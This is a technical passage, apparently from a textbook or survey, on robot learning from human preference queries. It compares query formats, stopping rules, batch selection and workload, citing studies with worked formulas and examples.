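| Choice of two, plus one of seven features | 14 | 3.8 | A second question |
| Slider with 21 positions | 21 | 4.4 | Judging how much better one option is |
| Separate choices on five qualities | 32 | 5.0 | Four more judgements |
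| Choice of two, plus a reason in words | No fixed number | No fixed limit | Saying or typing a sentence |

### Forced choice and "about equal"

Under a forced choice, which follows the Bradley-Terry model, a teacher with no preference still has to pick something, and the software treats the guess as evidence. Bıyık and colleagues included a model with a third answer in their 2019 paper:

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))]

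P(about equal) = [exp(2δ) − 1] × P(A) × P(B)

P(B) is the same as P(A) with the two rewards swapped. The constant δ is the smallest difference in reward the teacher is likely to notice, and setting it to zero restores the forced choice. With δ = 1, the value used in the simulations, the teacher answers "about equal" 46% of the time when the rewards are equal and 10% of the time when they differ by 3.

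In the earlier cup example, handover A is wide but tipped and handover B is close but level. The teacher would answer "about equal" 35% of the time under the "mostly clearance" candidate and 22% of the time under the "level cup only" candidate, so that answer would raise the probability of "mostly clearance" from 50% to 61%. Picking A would raise it to 92%, compared with 87% under a forced choice, because a nearly indifferent teacher might have answered "about equal" instead. Adding the "about equal" option raises the expected information gain only from 0.34 to 0.39 bits.

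Scripted teachers gave fewer wrong answers when they could say that two options were about equal, and the robot learned faster. Bıyık and colleagues did not test this answer with people. The people in their studies had to choose one of the options.

Designers also have to decide what a tie means. The model above treats it as evidence that the rewards are close. DAPPER used "can't decide" answers to learn which pairs people could judge. People may also report a tie because they couldn't see any difference, which is evidence more about the display than about their preferences. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't tell" would let the software handle these cases differently.

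### Ranking

The usual model for rankings, called Plackett-Luce, is the series of choices described earlier. For three behaviours,

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))] × exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))]

If A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the teacher picks A first 67% of the time and then prefers B to C 73% of the time, so the teacher gives the correct order 49% of the time. The teacher gives the reverse order 2% of the time.

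When the teacher ranks three behaviours, three viewings are enough to compare all three pairs. Asking about each pair separately would take six viewings, because each behaviour appears in two pairs. The three separate answers could carry up to three bits of information, slightly more than a ranking, because they can also be inconsistent, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If the teacher picks only the best of three, the answer carries at most 1.6 bits.

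Rankings can also reveal that a robot is learning from people who want different things. Suppose two members of a household have exactly opposite rewards and answer equally often. Their combined answers to every pair split 50/50, as they would if one person were guessing. Now suppose they rank three behaviours, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for one person and −1, 0 and 1 for the other. The orders ABC and CBA each come up 26% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

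Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, used this property to learn several rewards from answers that did not identify the person. They rely on a theorem that guarantees the software can separate M rewards, given unlimited answers, if the number of options K satisfies

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where the half brackets mean rounding down. For two rewards, this requires rankings of six behaviours, or 54 seconds of watching with nine-second handovers. Smaller rankings may work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. If the robot knows who is answering, it can avoid the problem by keeping a separate belief for each person, although it then has fewer answers to learn each reward from.

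### A sliding scale

A choice shows which behaviour the teacher prefers but not by how much. Separate scores for each behaviour would show this, but people may not score consistently. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a study of eight people who, unlike a scripted teacher, often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true rewards. The robot still learned almost as well from their ratings as from scripted ones.

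Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, kept the comparison and replaced the buttons with a slider. It runs from −1 (strongly prefer B) through 0 (no preference) to 1 (strongly prefer A). Their model of the teacher's answer is

s = [R(A) − R(B)] / (αG), limited to between −1 and 1

answer = s + noise, rounded to the nearest slider position

G is the largest reward difference between any two behaviours the robot could show, and α, between 0 and 1, controls how readily the teacher pushes the slider to the end. If G is 4, a teacher with α = 0.5 marks a reward difference of 1 at 0.5 on the slider, and one with α = 1 marks it at 0.25. The software therefore has to learn α along with the reward weights.

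The reward difference between the two handovers in the cup example is 3w₁ − 2w₂, where w₁ is the weight on clearance and w₂ the weight on levelness. Without noise, choosing A shows only that this difference is positive. If αG is 2, a slider answer of 0.5 shows that the difference equals 1, which rules out far more weight vectors.

People's answers are noisy, however. Wilde and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of the noise at 0.35 from a pilot with three people. With that much noise, 95% of the answers from a teacher who meant 0 would fall between about −0.7 and 0.7. If every intended position were equally likely, a slider answer would then carry about 0.9 bits, far below the limit of 4.4. A forced choice with the same noise would carry about 0.55 bits, so the slider would still be more informative.

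They compared the slider with a three-way choice of A, B or "about equal". In driving simulations with ten features and scripted teachers, alignment after 20 queries was roughly 0.1 higher with the slider, whether queries were chosen by information gain, by maximum regret or at random. They then ran two studies in which people watched videos of a Fetch robot serving a drink past a pan on a stove. The videos differed in the drink, the pan's orientation, the route, and the height and speed of the movement. Eighteen people took part in the study with random queries and 14 in the one with queries chosen for information gain. Everyone answered ten queries in each format, then ten more with the slider to test the learned rewards.

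| Mean | Slider, random queries | Three-way choice, random queries | Slider, information gain | Three-way choice, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of test answers (higher is better) | −36.2 | −51.2 | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| Rating of final behaviour, 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of answering, 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Rewards learned from the slider predicted people's answers significantly better in both studies (p < 0.001). The test answers also came from a slider, which could have favoured that format, but the slider kept its advantage when Wilde and colleagues repeated the first study's analysis with an equal mix of slider answers and choices. Still, if the logarithms are natural, even the best result was only slightly better than guessing evenly among the 21 positions, which would score −30.4.

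The slider's better predictions did not lead to behaviour that people rated significantly higher. Wilde and colleagues suspect that ten queries were enough to find a good way of serving the drink with either format. People found the slider harder to use (p < 0.01) and did not consider it more expressive. The extra effort may be worthwhile when the robot must predict choices between mediocre behaviours, but there is little evidence that the slider helps find one good behaviour in a simple task.

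### Naming the decisive feature

Instead of asking how much better one option is, the robot can ask why. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, followed each comparison with a question about which feature was most responsible for the teacher's preference. In their model, the probability of naming feature i is

P(feature i) ∝ exp(β |wᵢ[Φᵢ(A) − Φᵢ(B)]|)

where β is the rationality coefficient for feature questions. People are more likely to name a feature if the options differ a lot in it and it has a large weight. Under this model with β = 1, a teacher who picks handover A and names clearance raises the probability of "mostly clearance" from 50% to 98%, compared with 87% for the choice alone.

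That result overstates the certainty, because the formula ignores whether a feature counts for or against the chosen option. Levelness counts against A, so someone who picked A would be unlikely to give it as the reason, even if they cared mostly about levelness and picked A by mistake. If the formula uses the signed difference in favour of the chosen option instead of the absolute value, naming clearance raises the probability only to 88%. The extra question is more useful when several features favour the chosen option. Basu and colleagues mention a signed version but used the simpler one.

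In a pilot study, people also answered the comparisons more accurately when a feature question followed. The estimated rationality coefficient was 5.65 with feature questions and 1.6 without. For a reward difference of 1, these values correspond to picking the better option 99.6% and 83% of the time. Thinking about the reason for their choice may have helped people choose. But the software also tended to select pairs that differed in only a few features when a feature question would follow, which probably made the comparisons easier.

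Basu and colleagues then had ten students with driving experience teach a simulated car. Each student answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 with a feature question. The software chose both sets by volume removal from a pool of about 7,000 queries, with seven features such as speed, lane position and distance from other cars. In each of ten new road scenes, the students chose between the best trajectories under the two learned rewards. They preferred the trajectory from the reward learned with feature questions 74% of the time and rated it significantly higher for matching what they wanted.

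The students described the feature questions as useful, even though they were extra work. However, both methods used the same number of queries, so students answered up to twice as many questions with the format that included feature questions. The study doesn't show which format teaches the robot more per minute.

Students could also skip a feature question. In simulation, letting the scripted teacher answer "I don't know" when several features mattered about equally raised the probability of the true weights after 40 queries from 0.012 to 0.016. But the probability fell to 0.003 when query selection included a prediction of which questions the teacher would skip. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal, the selection rule they used, worked badly with this prediction, so other rules might not have the same problem.

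Teachers can answer feature questions only if they understand the features. For example, a teacher can say that a car's speed determined their choice, but not that the third output of an autoencoder did.

### Giving a reason in words

A teacher who can explain a choice in a sentence doesn't need a list of features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses these explanations to deal with spurious correlations, where an irrelevant property happens to accompany the preferred option. Suppose a robot is learning to pick up the larger of two boxes, and the larger one is red in every query. The teacher's choices fit "prefer large" and "prefer red" equally well, but the explanation "because the box is larger" shows that the teacher is choosing by size.

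Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a direction in the space where a neural network represents trajectories:

1. A pretrained language model converts the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable network converts each trajectory into a vector φ, and the trajectory's reward is φ·θ.
2. The software splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a part at right angles to it. The reward splits into two parts in the same way.
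3. Training adjusts the trajectory network so that the reward along ψ predicts the teacher's choice under the Bradley-Terry model.
4. In the strict version, training also pushes the remaining reward to be the same for both options, so that it can't explain the choice. A looser version only encourages the stated reason to explain more of the choice than everything else does.
5. A further penalty stops the reward along ψ from taking over completely, because the rest may still contain useful information about the task.

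Suppose the reason vector is (1, 0), the task vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the network represents the chosen trajectory as (2, 1) and the other as (1, 0). The total rewards are 2.2 and 0.8. The parts along the stated reason are 1.6 and 0.8, and only the difference between these parts, 0.8, is used to predict the choice. The remaining parts are 0.6 and 0, and the strict version penalises their squared difference, 0.36. If colour causes this remaining difference, training will reduce colour's influence.

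Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulation, with programs providing all the choices and reasons. A simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, whose colour was the same in every training query for a given task. They then swapped the colours. In the experiment with two tasks, ordinary preference learning ranked 54% of pairs correctly for picking up the larger cube. Training on both tasks together raised this to 60%, and the strict version of ReCouPLe reached 82%. When the network used camera images, accuracy was 17% with ordinary learning and 71% with ReCouPLe. Because 17% is much worse than guessing, the result suggests that the ordinary model relied on colour.

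Reasons didn't always improve accuracy. With four tasks, the strict version was slightly less accurate than training without reasons when the arm had to pull the larger cube (86% against 91%). But when only a quarter of the answers included a reason, accuracy on the picking task was still 78%. A robot could therefore ask for reasons only occasionally, which would save the teacher most of the extra work.

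These tests used unusually good reasons. Every choice in the cube tasks depended on size, and every reason correctly mentioned it. In another set of simulated tasks, the program had several possible reasons and picked one with probability

P(reason j) = exp(Δⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Δₖ)

where Δⱼ is how much component j of the reward favours the chosen option. People may give a convenient reason instead of the real one, or mention one reason when two mattered. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect, and they have not tested the method on physical robots.

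Teachers can also describe their preferences in words instead of comparing behaviours. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) had ten adults with paralysis watch videos of a Stretch 3 robot fetching items in a kitchen. Participants took an average of 6 minutes 16 seconds to comment freely by voice or text, and 4 minutes 10 seconds to complete a questionnaire on how fast and how close the robot should move and how often it should notify them. Comparing every pair of settings would have required 153 answers, but the researchers stopped participants after 30 minutes, when they had completed about 41. Participants reported lower workload on every NASA-TLX scale when commenting than when comparing.

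This is good evidence against asking people with paralysis to compare every pair, but weaker evidence against comparisons in general. A robot that chose its queries carefully would not ask all 153. At the participants' pace of about 44 seconds per pair, someone could make eight comparisons in the time it took to comment. The study did not test how much a robot could learn from eight well-chosen comparisons.

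### Judging several qualities separately

It is hard to say which robot did better overall when one plates toast neatly but touches it with its gripper, and the other uses the spatula but drops the toast. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (June 2026), Torne, Mahajan and colleagues proposed asking about each quality separately. The teacher watches two videos side by side, names the qualities that matter, such as speed or hygiene, and picks the better video on each. They can also call the two equivalent, and the software then discards that answer.

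The choice model is Bradley-Terry with a separate reward for each quality l:

P(A is better on l) = 1 / [1 + exp(r(B, l) − r(A, l))]

One network learns all these rewards. It takes the video and the name of the quality as inputs, so it can treat "fast" and "speed" as similar. Five separate choices can provide up to five bits of information, but fewer if the qualities are correlated. For example, if the faster video is always the smoother one, asking which is smoother adds no information once the teacher has said which is faster.

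Separate answers also don't show how the teacher would trade one quality for another. In the cup example, a teacher who cares mostly about clearance and one who cares only about a level cup would both say that A has better clearance and B is more level, so their answers don't distinguish them. Freeform Preference Learning avoids combining the qualities into one reward. It trains the robot's policy on recorded behaviours labelled with their scores on each quality, and someone then requests the scores they want. That person has to decide the trade-offs, and Torne and colleagues list the need to choose suitable scores as a limitation.

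The experiments covered four tasks on a physical Franka arm, with 20 attempts per task for each method. Teachers judged videos of the real robot. In two control conditions, they instead picked the better behaviour overall. One control used the same number of pairs as the freeform condition, and the other collected roughly the same number of answers. Filtered behaviour cloning, which used no preferences, imitated the original demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts.

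| Success rate | Set the table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube into chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeform preferences | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall choice, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall choice, similar number of answers | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |

The average success rate was 38 percentage points higher than that of the next-best method, filtered behaviour cloning. Part of this gain comes from the bowl task, where the robot had to put the cube into whichever of three bowls the researchers requested. A single overall score can't specify a bowl, so methods without separate scores were close to guessing. Without this task, the gain is about 33 points. The shorts result is less certain than the others because the gap is small for 20 attempts and the control with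 more answers had only 1,336, well short of a full match.

In simulation, the controls came closer to freeform preferences. When the robot had to put two objects into the correct boxes in the correct order, it succeeded 84% of the time with freeform preferences, compared with 73% for overall choices with matched pairs and 79% with matched answers. With only three training runs per method, these differences are within the margin of error. In the other task, placing a nut on a peg, the robot succeeded in every attempt with freeform preferences, and in 89% and 95% of attempts with the two controls. Freeform preferences mainly made the robot faster, at about 250 steps instead of nearly 400. The demonstrations included fast placements only on the left-hand peg, but the robot learned to place the nut quickly on the right-hand one.

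The results from the physical tasks are stronger evidence for having teachers judge qualities separately than for letting them name the qualities. According to the paper's appendix, teachers chose their own qualities for the toast task, while the researchers fixed them in advance for the other three. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes teachers naming their own qualities for folding shorts too. For the toast task, teachers used 41 labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics.

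### The time and the teachers behind those results

Torne and colleagues report that separate judgements took about half as long per label as overall choices (1.85 times as fast, according to the appendix), because the teacher watches a pair once and then gives several answers about it. But teachers gave about five labels per pair of toast videos (1,477 labels for 295 pairs), so if the saving applied to this task, each pair took about 2.7 times as long as a single overall choice.

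For the same number of pairs, the freeform teachers did considerably more work. But roughly matching their number of answers in the toast task required 1,492 overall choices, which at those rates would have taken nearly twice as long as the 1,477 separate labels. The robot trained on those overall choices succeeded in only 10% of its attempts, compared with 70% for the one trained on freeform preferences, so the extra time per pair seems to have been worthwhile.

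The people giving the answers may not have been typical teachers, however. The paper's contributions statement credits three of its authors, Torne, Mahajan and Abhijnya Bhat, with work that included collecting preferences for the physical tasks, but doesn't specify whether they judged the videos themselves or organised others to do so. Researchers who know how the method works would find it easier to choose useful qualities and apply them consistently. Someone teaching a robot at home might name fewer qualities, or might not think of hygiene until the robot had picked up toast with its gripper. The timing also doesn't show how tiring the judgements were, and the study did not measure workload with NASA-TLX or ease ratings.

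## How many questions to ask and when to stop

Answering a preference query takes the teacher's time, and on a physical robot most of it may go on something other than answering. A session of N queries lasts roughly

time = N × (viewing + resetting + deciding + computing)

In the JACO study by Dennler and colleagues, each query showed three nine-second handovers, so ten rankings take at least 4.5 minutes of viewing, plus time to reset the arm and decide on each answer. The resetting and deciding times in the budget below are assumptions. The computing time comes from the study, where every method chose its next query in less than a second.

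| | One ranking | Ten rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing three handovers once | 27 s | 4 min 30 s |
| Resetting the arm, 5 s per handover | 15 s | 2 min 30 s |
| Deciding | 10 s | 1 min 40 s |
| Computing the next query | under 1 s | under 10 s |
| Total | about 52 s | about 8 min 40 s |

At this rate, a teacher can complete five rankings in a five-minute session, less than half of the 11 that viewing time alone would allow. Replaying one handover per query would add more than two minutes to the time needed for the ten rankings.

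If the robot has to generate new trajectories, as in the Fetch study, computation can take almost as long as everything else. Software could reduce some of this wait by preparing the next query while the arm performs the current one. It would have to prepare a query for each possible answer, so two for a pair and six for a ranking of three.

### A rule for stopping

A fixed number of queries is simple, but some teachers' preferences are easier to learn than others'. Bıyık and colleagues proposed a stopping rule in 2019 that adapts to what the robot has learned. They give each query Q a cost c(Q), in bits, and score it by

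net value = information gain − c(Q)

As in the query loop described earlier, the robot stops when even the best query has a negative net value. Suppose every query costs 0.10 bits and the best available queries have these expected gains:

| Question | Expected gain | Net value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 1.06 |

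The session ends after three questions. The robot can't calculate all the gains in advance, because each one depends on the answers before it. It would also ask the fourth question if the cost were 0.05, and would stop after two if the cost were 0.30.

It may seem that a poor question could still be worth asking if it led to better ones. The proof by Bıyık and colleagues that this never happens starts from a list of k queries. On average, knowing the earlier answers can only reduce what a later answer adds, so the list as a whole yields no more than the sum of what each query would yield if the robot asked it now. Each of those has a net value no higher than that of the best query, so

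gain from all k answers − total cost ≤ k × (net value of the best query)

If the best query has a negative net value, so does every list.

This argument works for a list of queries fixed in advance, but the robot chooses each query after seeing the previous answer. Suppose it doesn't know which hand the teacher wants the cup in, or whether they like it handed over close or at arm's length, and all four combinations are equally likely. One query would identify the hand with 90% reliability, which is worth 0.53 bits. Another compares a close and a distant handover to the right hand. Someone who wants the cup in that hand would always answer correctly and anyone else would guess, so this query is worth 0.50 bits. If the rule subtracts 0.60 bits for each query, the robot stops without asking either. But after an answer to the hand query, asking about closeness for the hand it indicates would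 be worth 0.90 bits. Together, the two answers would provide 1.43 bits, more than the 1.20 subtracted for them.

The rule can therefore stop too early. In simulation, it still ended sessions with close to the best total of gains minus costs on every task. The rule also relies on the robot's belief being right. A robot that lacks the feature the teacher cares about may become confident in the wrong reward and stop asking questions.

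### Setting the cost

Choosing the 0.10 is the hard part. If a ranking takes 52 seconds, 0.10 bits per ranking means that a minute of the teacher's time is worth about 0.12 bits, and few designers would have an opinion on whether that is too much. The value of a bit also varies, because some answers would not change what the robot does.

Bıyık and colleagues set the cost by simulation. For each of 100 scripted teachers, they found the first point at which alignment had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three queries in a row, then recorded the cost that would have ended the session there. They averaged these costs and tested the result on 100 new scripted teachers. The average reflects when learning tends to level off, not how long a person takes to answer, and alignment can level off at a poor value.

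They tried a constant cost and the penalty mentioned earlier, which favours pairs differing mainly in one feature:

c(Q) = ε − (largest feature difference − second-largest feature difference)

Here ε has to exceed the largest such gap in the bank. Otherwise some pair has a negative cost, and the robot would keep asking about it even after the answers stopped being informative.

These experiments did not test the stopping rule with people, because everyone in the 2019 study answered a fixed number of queries. A designer could instead set a maximum number of queries, based on the longest session teachers will accept and how long a query takes in a pilot, and use the stopping rule only to finish early. Teachers can also decide for themselves when to stop, as they did in the dish-stacking study by Habibian and colleagues, but they need some way to see what the robot has learned.

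### Asking in batches

If choosing a query is slow, the software can choose several at once and let the teacher answer them without interruption. On five simulated tasks, Bıyık and Sadigh found that choosing queries one at a time took an average of 79 to 189 seconds per query, depending on the task, while choosing them in batches of ten took 4 to 6 seconds per query. For ten queries, the teacher would wait a total of 13 to 31 minutes with the first method and a minute or less with the second.

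The comparison is somewhat unfair to single queries, because the single-query method searched for new trajectories while the batch method picked from 500,000 pairs that the researchers had sampled beforehand. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this, but point out that choosing queries one at a time would still be slower, because the software has to sample the belief again after every answer.

The ten highest-scoring pairs may all ask nearly the same thing. The most successful remedy in the study was successive elimination:

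1. The software scores all the pairs and keeps the best 200.
2. It finds the two remaining queries with the most similar feature differences and discards the one with the lower score.
3. It repeats step 2 until ten queries are left.

Suppose it has to reduce four queries about handovers to two.

| Query | Difference in clearance | Difference in levelness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
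| Q | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| R | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| S | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

P and Q are the closest pair, so the software removes Q. R and S are the next closest, so it removes S. The teacher then gets one question about clearance and one about levelness, whereas picking the two highest scores would have produced two about clearance. This method can miss a duplicate that shows the same options in the opposite order. Swapping the options in P changes its differences to (−1.0, −0.1), which is very far from P although the question is the same. The software should therefore check both orders when it measures similarity.

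In a batch of ten, the robot can't adapt its questions to the teacher's answers, because it chooses the tenth question without knowing the first nine answers. On an abstract control problem with a noisy scripted teacher, choosing queries one at a time needed the fewest answers to reach a given alignment. Successive elimination came next on average and did significantly better than taking the ten highest-scoring queries. All the batch methods beat random queries. On the moon-landing and tossing tasks, choosing queries one at a time did worse than choosing them in batches, probably because the search for new trajectories got stuck on mediocre pairs.

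Ten people also answered 150 batch-selected queries in simulated driving and tossing tasks. About 70 answers were enough for safe, sensible driving and 100 for a reasonable tossing reward. Nobody answered queries selected one at a time for comparison, so the study doesn't show how many extra answers the batches required.

A batch of ten questions makes little sense for the JACO arm, because it could use up the whole session before the robot adapted to any answer. The stopping rule would also apply only between batches, so a teacher might answer several questions that were no longer worth asking. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them, since early answers are the most informative. Batches are unnecessary with a bank of trajectories and a method as fast as CMA-ES-IG, which needs only milliseconds. They remain useful for neural-network rewards, which are slow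 to retrain, and for questions that several people can answer in parallel.

### Asking only when the answer would change the action

Queries don't have to come in a separate teaching session. A robot already carrying a cup could stop and ask, but an interruption is only justified if the answer might change what it does next. Myers and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Before deployment, they train the robot on many versions of a task, each with a different reward, so that it can estimate Q(a), the total reward to expect after action a, under any of them. During the task, it keeps a belief over these rewards and considers pairs of possible actions to ask about:

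value of asking = Σ P(answer) × max_a E[Q(a) | answer] − max_a E[Q(a)]

The sum covers the possible answers, and E is the average over the belief. The robot asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise continues without asking. This formula follows the paper's verbal description rather than its printed formula, which finds the best action under each candidate reward before averaging and would therefore give every question a value of zero.

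Suppose a robot reaches a laptop and can go around it or over it. The teacher is equally likely to be cautious or in a hurry.

| Expected total reward | Cautious teacher | Hurried teacher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go around | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Go over | 2 | 8 | 5 |

If the robot doesn't ask, it goes around, and its expected reward is 8. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, the expected reward is 10 with a cautious teacher and 8 with a hurried one, or 9 on average, so the question is worth 1. If the teacher answers correctly only 90% of the time, the question is worth 0.5. If both kinds of teacher preferred going around, the question would be worth nothing, although the answer might still reveal which kind of teacher the robot had.

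The threshold is easier to interpret than a cost in bits because it is measured in reward, so a designer can ask how much better the robot's behaviour would have to be to justify an interruption. In practice, Myers and colleagues picked a threshold that produced the number of queries they wanted.

The simulated driving study described earlier compared this rule with asking whenever the robot was uncertain about the value of its situation and with asking at random moments.

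| Mean | Value of asking | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeats of the previous question | 0.0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| "The car asked questions at the important decision points", 1 to 7 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Departure from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |

Most of the uncertainty rule's questions were repeats, presumably because the answers did little to reduce the uncertainty that triggered those questions. Participants rated the value-based rule significantly higher than both alternatives for asking at important points. Its advantage over the uncertainty rule was not significant for the other ratings, such as how well the car drove. The speed figures include only participants who cared more about speed than about staying in a lane.

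The evidence from physical robots is more limited. In simulation, a robot arm had to push a block to a goal that only a scripted expert knew. The value-based rule led to significantly better pushing with fewer queries than either alternative. The team then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Fetch robot, again with a scripted expert, and the robot pushed a cup to a taped square on the table. They report this for starting positions where the method had already succeeded in simulation, so the demonstration shows that the method can work on hardware but not how reliably.

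The calculation also assumes that the teacher answers immediately. Unlike a robot arm, a car in traffic often can't wait for an answer. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting useful questions several steps ahead to give people more time to respond.

### Tiredness, difficulty and interruptions

Scripted teachers don't get tired, so simulations can't show how many queries a person can answer well. Fatigue could greatly reduce how much the robot learns. If a teacher picks the better option 95% of the time on a query that splits the candidate rewards evenly, the answer provides 0.71 bits of information. If tiredness lowers the teacher's accuracy to 80%, the answer provides only 0.28 bits. A robot that still assumes 95% accuracy will overestimate what it learns from each answer and keep asking for too long.

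Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that choosing questions only for the robot's benefit can make teachers slower or less accurate, which offsets some of the gain from asking fewer questions. They designed a strategy that reduces workload by accounting for the flow from one question to the next, and a hybrid that also accounts for the robot's uncertainty. In a study where 26 people taught a physical NAO, a small humanoid robot, the hybrid was a good compromise between learning performance and workload.

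A robot could apply this to preference queries by subtracting a small penalty from the information value of any query that changes the subject. Suppose the teacher has just compared two handovers for clearance. The best next query about levelness would yield 0.30 bits, and the best one about clearance would yield 0.27. With a penalty of 0.05 bits, the robot would stay with clearance until a query on another subject offered more than 0.05 bits more. Whether this helps depends on the person, since several similar questions in a row could become tedious.

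*Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a teacher can't be expected to watch a robot all the time when it learns over a long period. In the paper's human study, people completed 77.5% more work than with an earlier version of the method. The robot received 48.5% less feedback, but its performance did not decrease. The study tested feedback during reinforcement learning, not comparisons, but its result suggests that a time budget should separate minutes that need the teacher's attention from minutes when the teacher can do something else. For example, the teacher could look away while an arm resets itself, provided the robot signals when the next handover is about to start.

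### Choosing between comparisons and other kinds of feedback

Sometimes the best next question isn't a comparison. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, let the robot choose among four kinds of feedback. To compare them, they treat every answer as accepting some trajectories and rejecting others:

P(answer | w) = Σ_accepted exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ_accepted or rejected exp(β R(ξ))

| Feedback | Accepted | Rejected | Assigned cost |
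|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The teacher's trajectory | All other trajectories | 20 |
| Correction | The corrected trajectory | The robot's original | 15 |
| Comparison | The chosen trajectory | The other option | 10 |
| Approval | The robot's trajectory | All other trajectories | 5 |

Disapproval swaps the accepted and rejected trajectories and has the same cost as approval. For each kind of feedback, the software finds the query with the highest information gain. It then divides each gain by the logarithm of the cost and asks the query with the highest result.

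The logarithm makes a big difference. Suppose the four best queries have these expected gains:

| | Demonstration | Correction | Comparison | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, bits | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Gain ÷ log(cost) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Gain ÷ cost | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

INQUIRE would ask for a demonstration, while dividing by the cost itself would favour asking for approval. In INQUIRE, a demonstration has twice the cost of a comparison but needs only 1.3 times the information to be chosen over it. The choice can also depend on the units. If the costs were in minutes, converting them to seconds would lower this factor from 1.3 to 1.1. Dividing by the cost itself would avoid this problem and match the usual meaning of information per unit of cost. Neither version gives the robot a rule for when to stop, because the result stays positive as long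 as there is anything left to learn.

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated tasks with a scripted teacher. When all types of query were assumed to take the teacher equal effort, it usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, much like DemPref. On a task where demonstrations were unavailable, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries and then comparisons. When the types were assigned different levels of effort, it asked for approval more often. On average, it learned better than DemPref and than robots restricted to one kind of feedback. Its advantage was clearest when every query started from the same situation, so that further demonstrations would mostly repeat the first.

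The scripted teacher gave the best response it could find. People make mistakes, which affect each kind of feedback differently. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, notes that a poor demonstration may still complete the task, but a mistaken approval conveys the opposite of what the teacher meant. He suggests a separate rationality coefficient for each kind of feedback. In a later in-person study with a different learning method, he reports that the learning and the robot's choice of feedback largely resembled his simulations.

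The effort values of 20, 15, 10 and 5 were examples, not measurements. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, had already measured some of the effort involved. They recruited 144 people online, half for a simulated moon-landing game and half for an image-captioning task. In the game, participants answered five questions of each of four kinds. They landed the craft themselves with four controls, gave a landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two landings, or used a slider to mark the best part of one.

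Choosing between two landings took people significantly longer than demonstrating one or giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they were less confident in their answers. They also rated choosing as more mentally demanding than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but not significantly more demanding than demonstrating. Marking the best part of a landing was the slowest and most demanding task. People still ranked comparisons second, behind demonstrations and ahead of thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback.

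Participants also pressed a key whenever a circle turned pink. Slower reactions suggest that the main task takes more attention. In the game, reactions were slower during demonstrations than during the thumbs task, with no significant difference for comparisons. This doesn't match participants' own ratings of effort, and Koppol and colleagues suggest that other factors affect how demanding a task feels.

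These results cast doubt on INQUIRE's assumption that a comparison takes half as much effort as a demonstration, at least for a game with simple controls. Moving a real arm is harder, and in the Franka studies described earlier the clearest difference was in physical demand. Marking part of a landing is also different from physically correcting an arm, so the study doesn't show how much effort corrections take. A designer who wants the robot to choose which kind of feedback to request would need to measure the effort each kind takes with the intended teachers and the actual robot, since the best kind to request may depend on how hard a teacher finds the arm to move.

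## Checking the learned reward

When the teacher stops answering, the robot has a learned reward but no true reward to compare it with. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing what the person values, so any check is partial. A designer can repeat some pairs, test the reward on unseen comparisons, optimise it and watch the resulting behaviour, and then try new situations. Each check takes more effort than the one before, and a reward that passes the early checks can still fail the later ones.

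### Repeating some pairs

Asking a few questions twice shows how reliable the teacher is. Suppose each answer is independently right 90% of the time, where "right" means the answer the teacher would give with a clear view and plenty of time. Two answers to the same pair agree if both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

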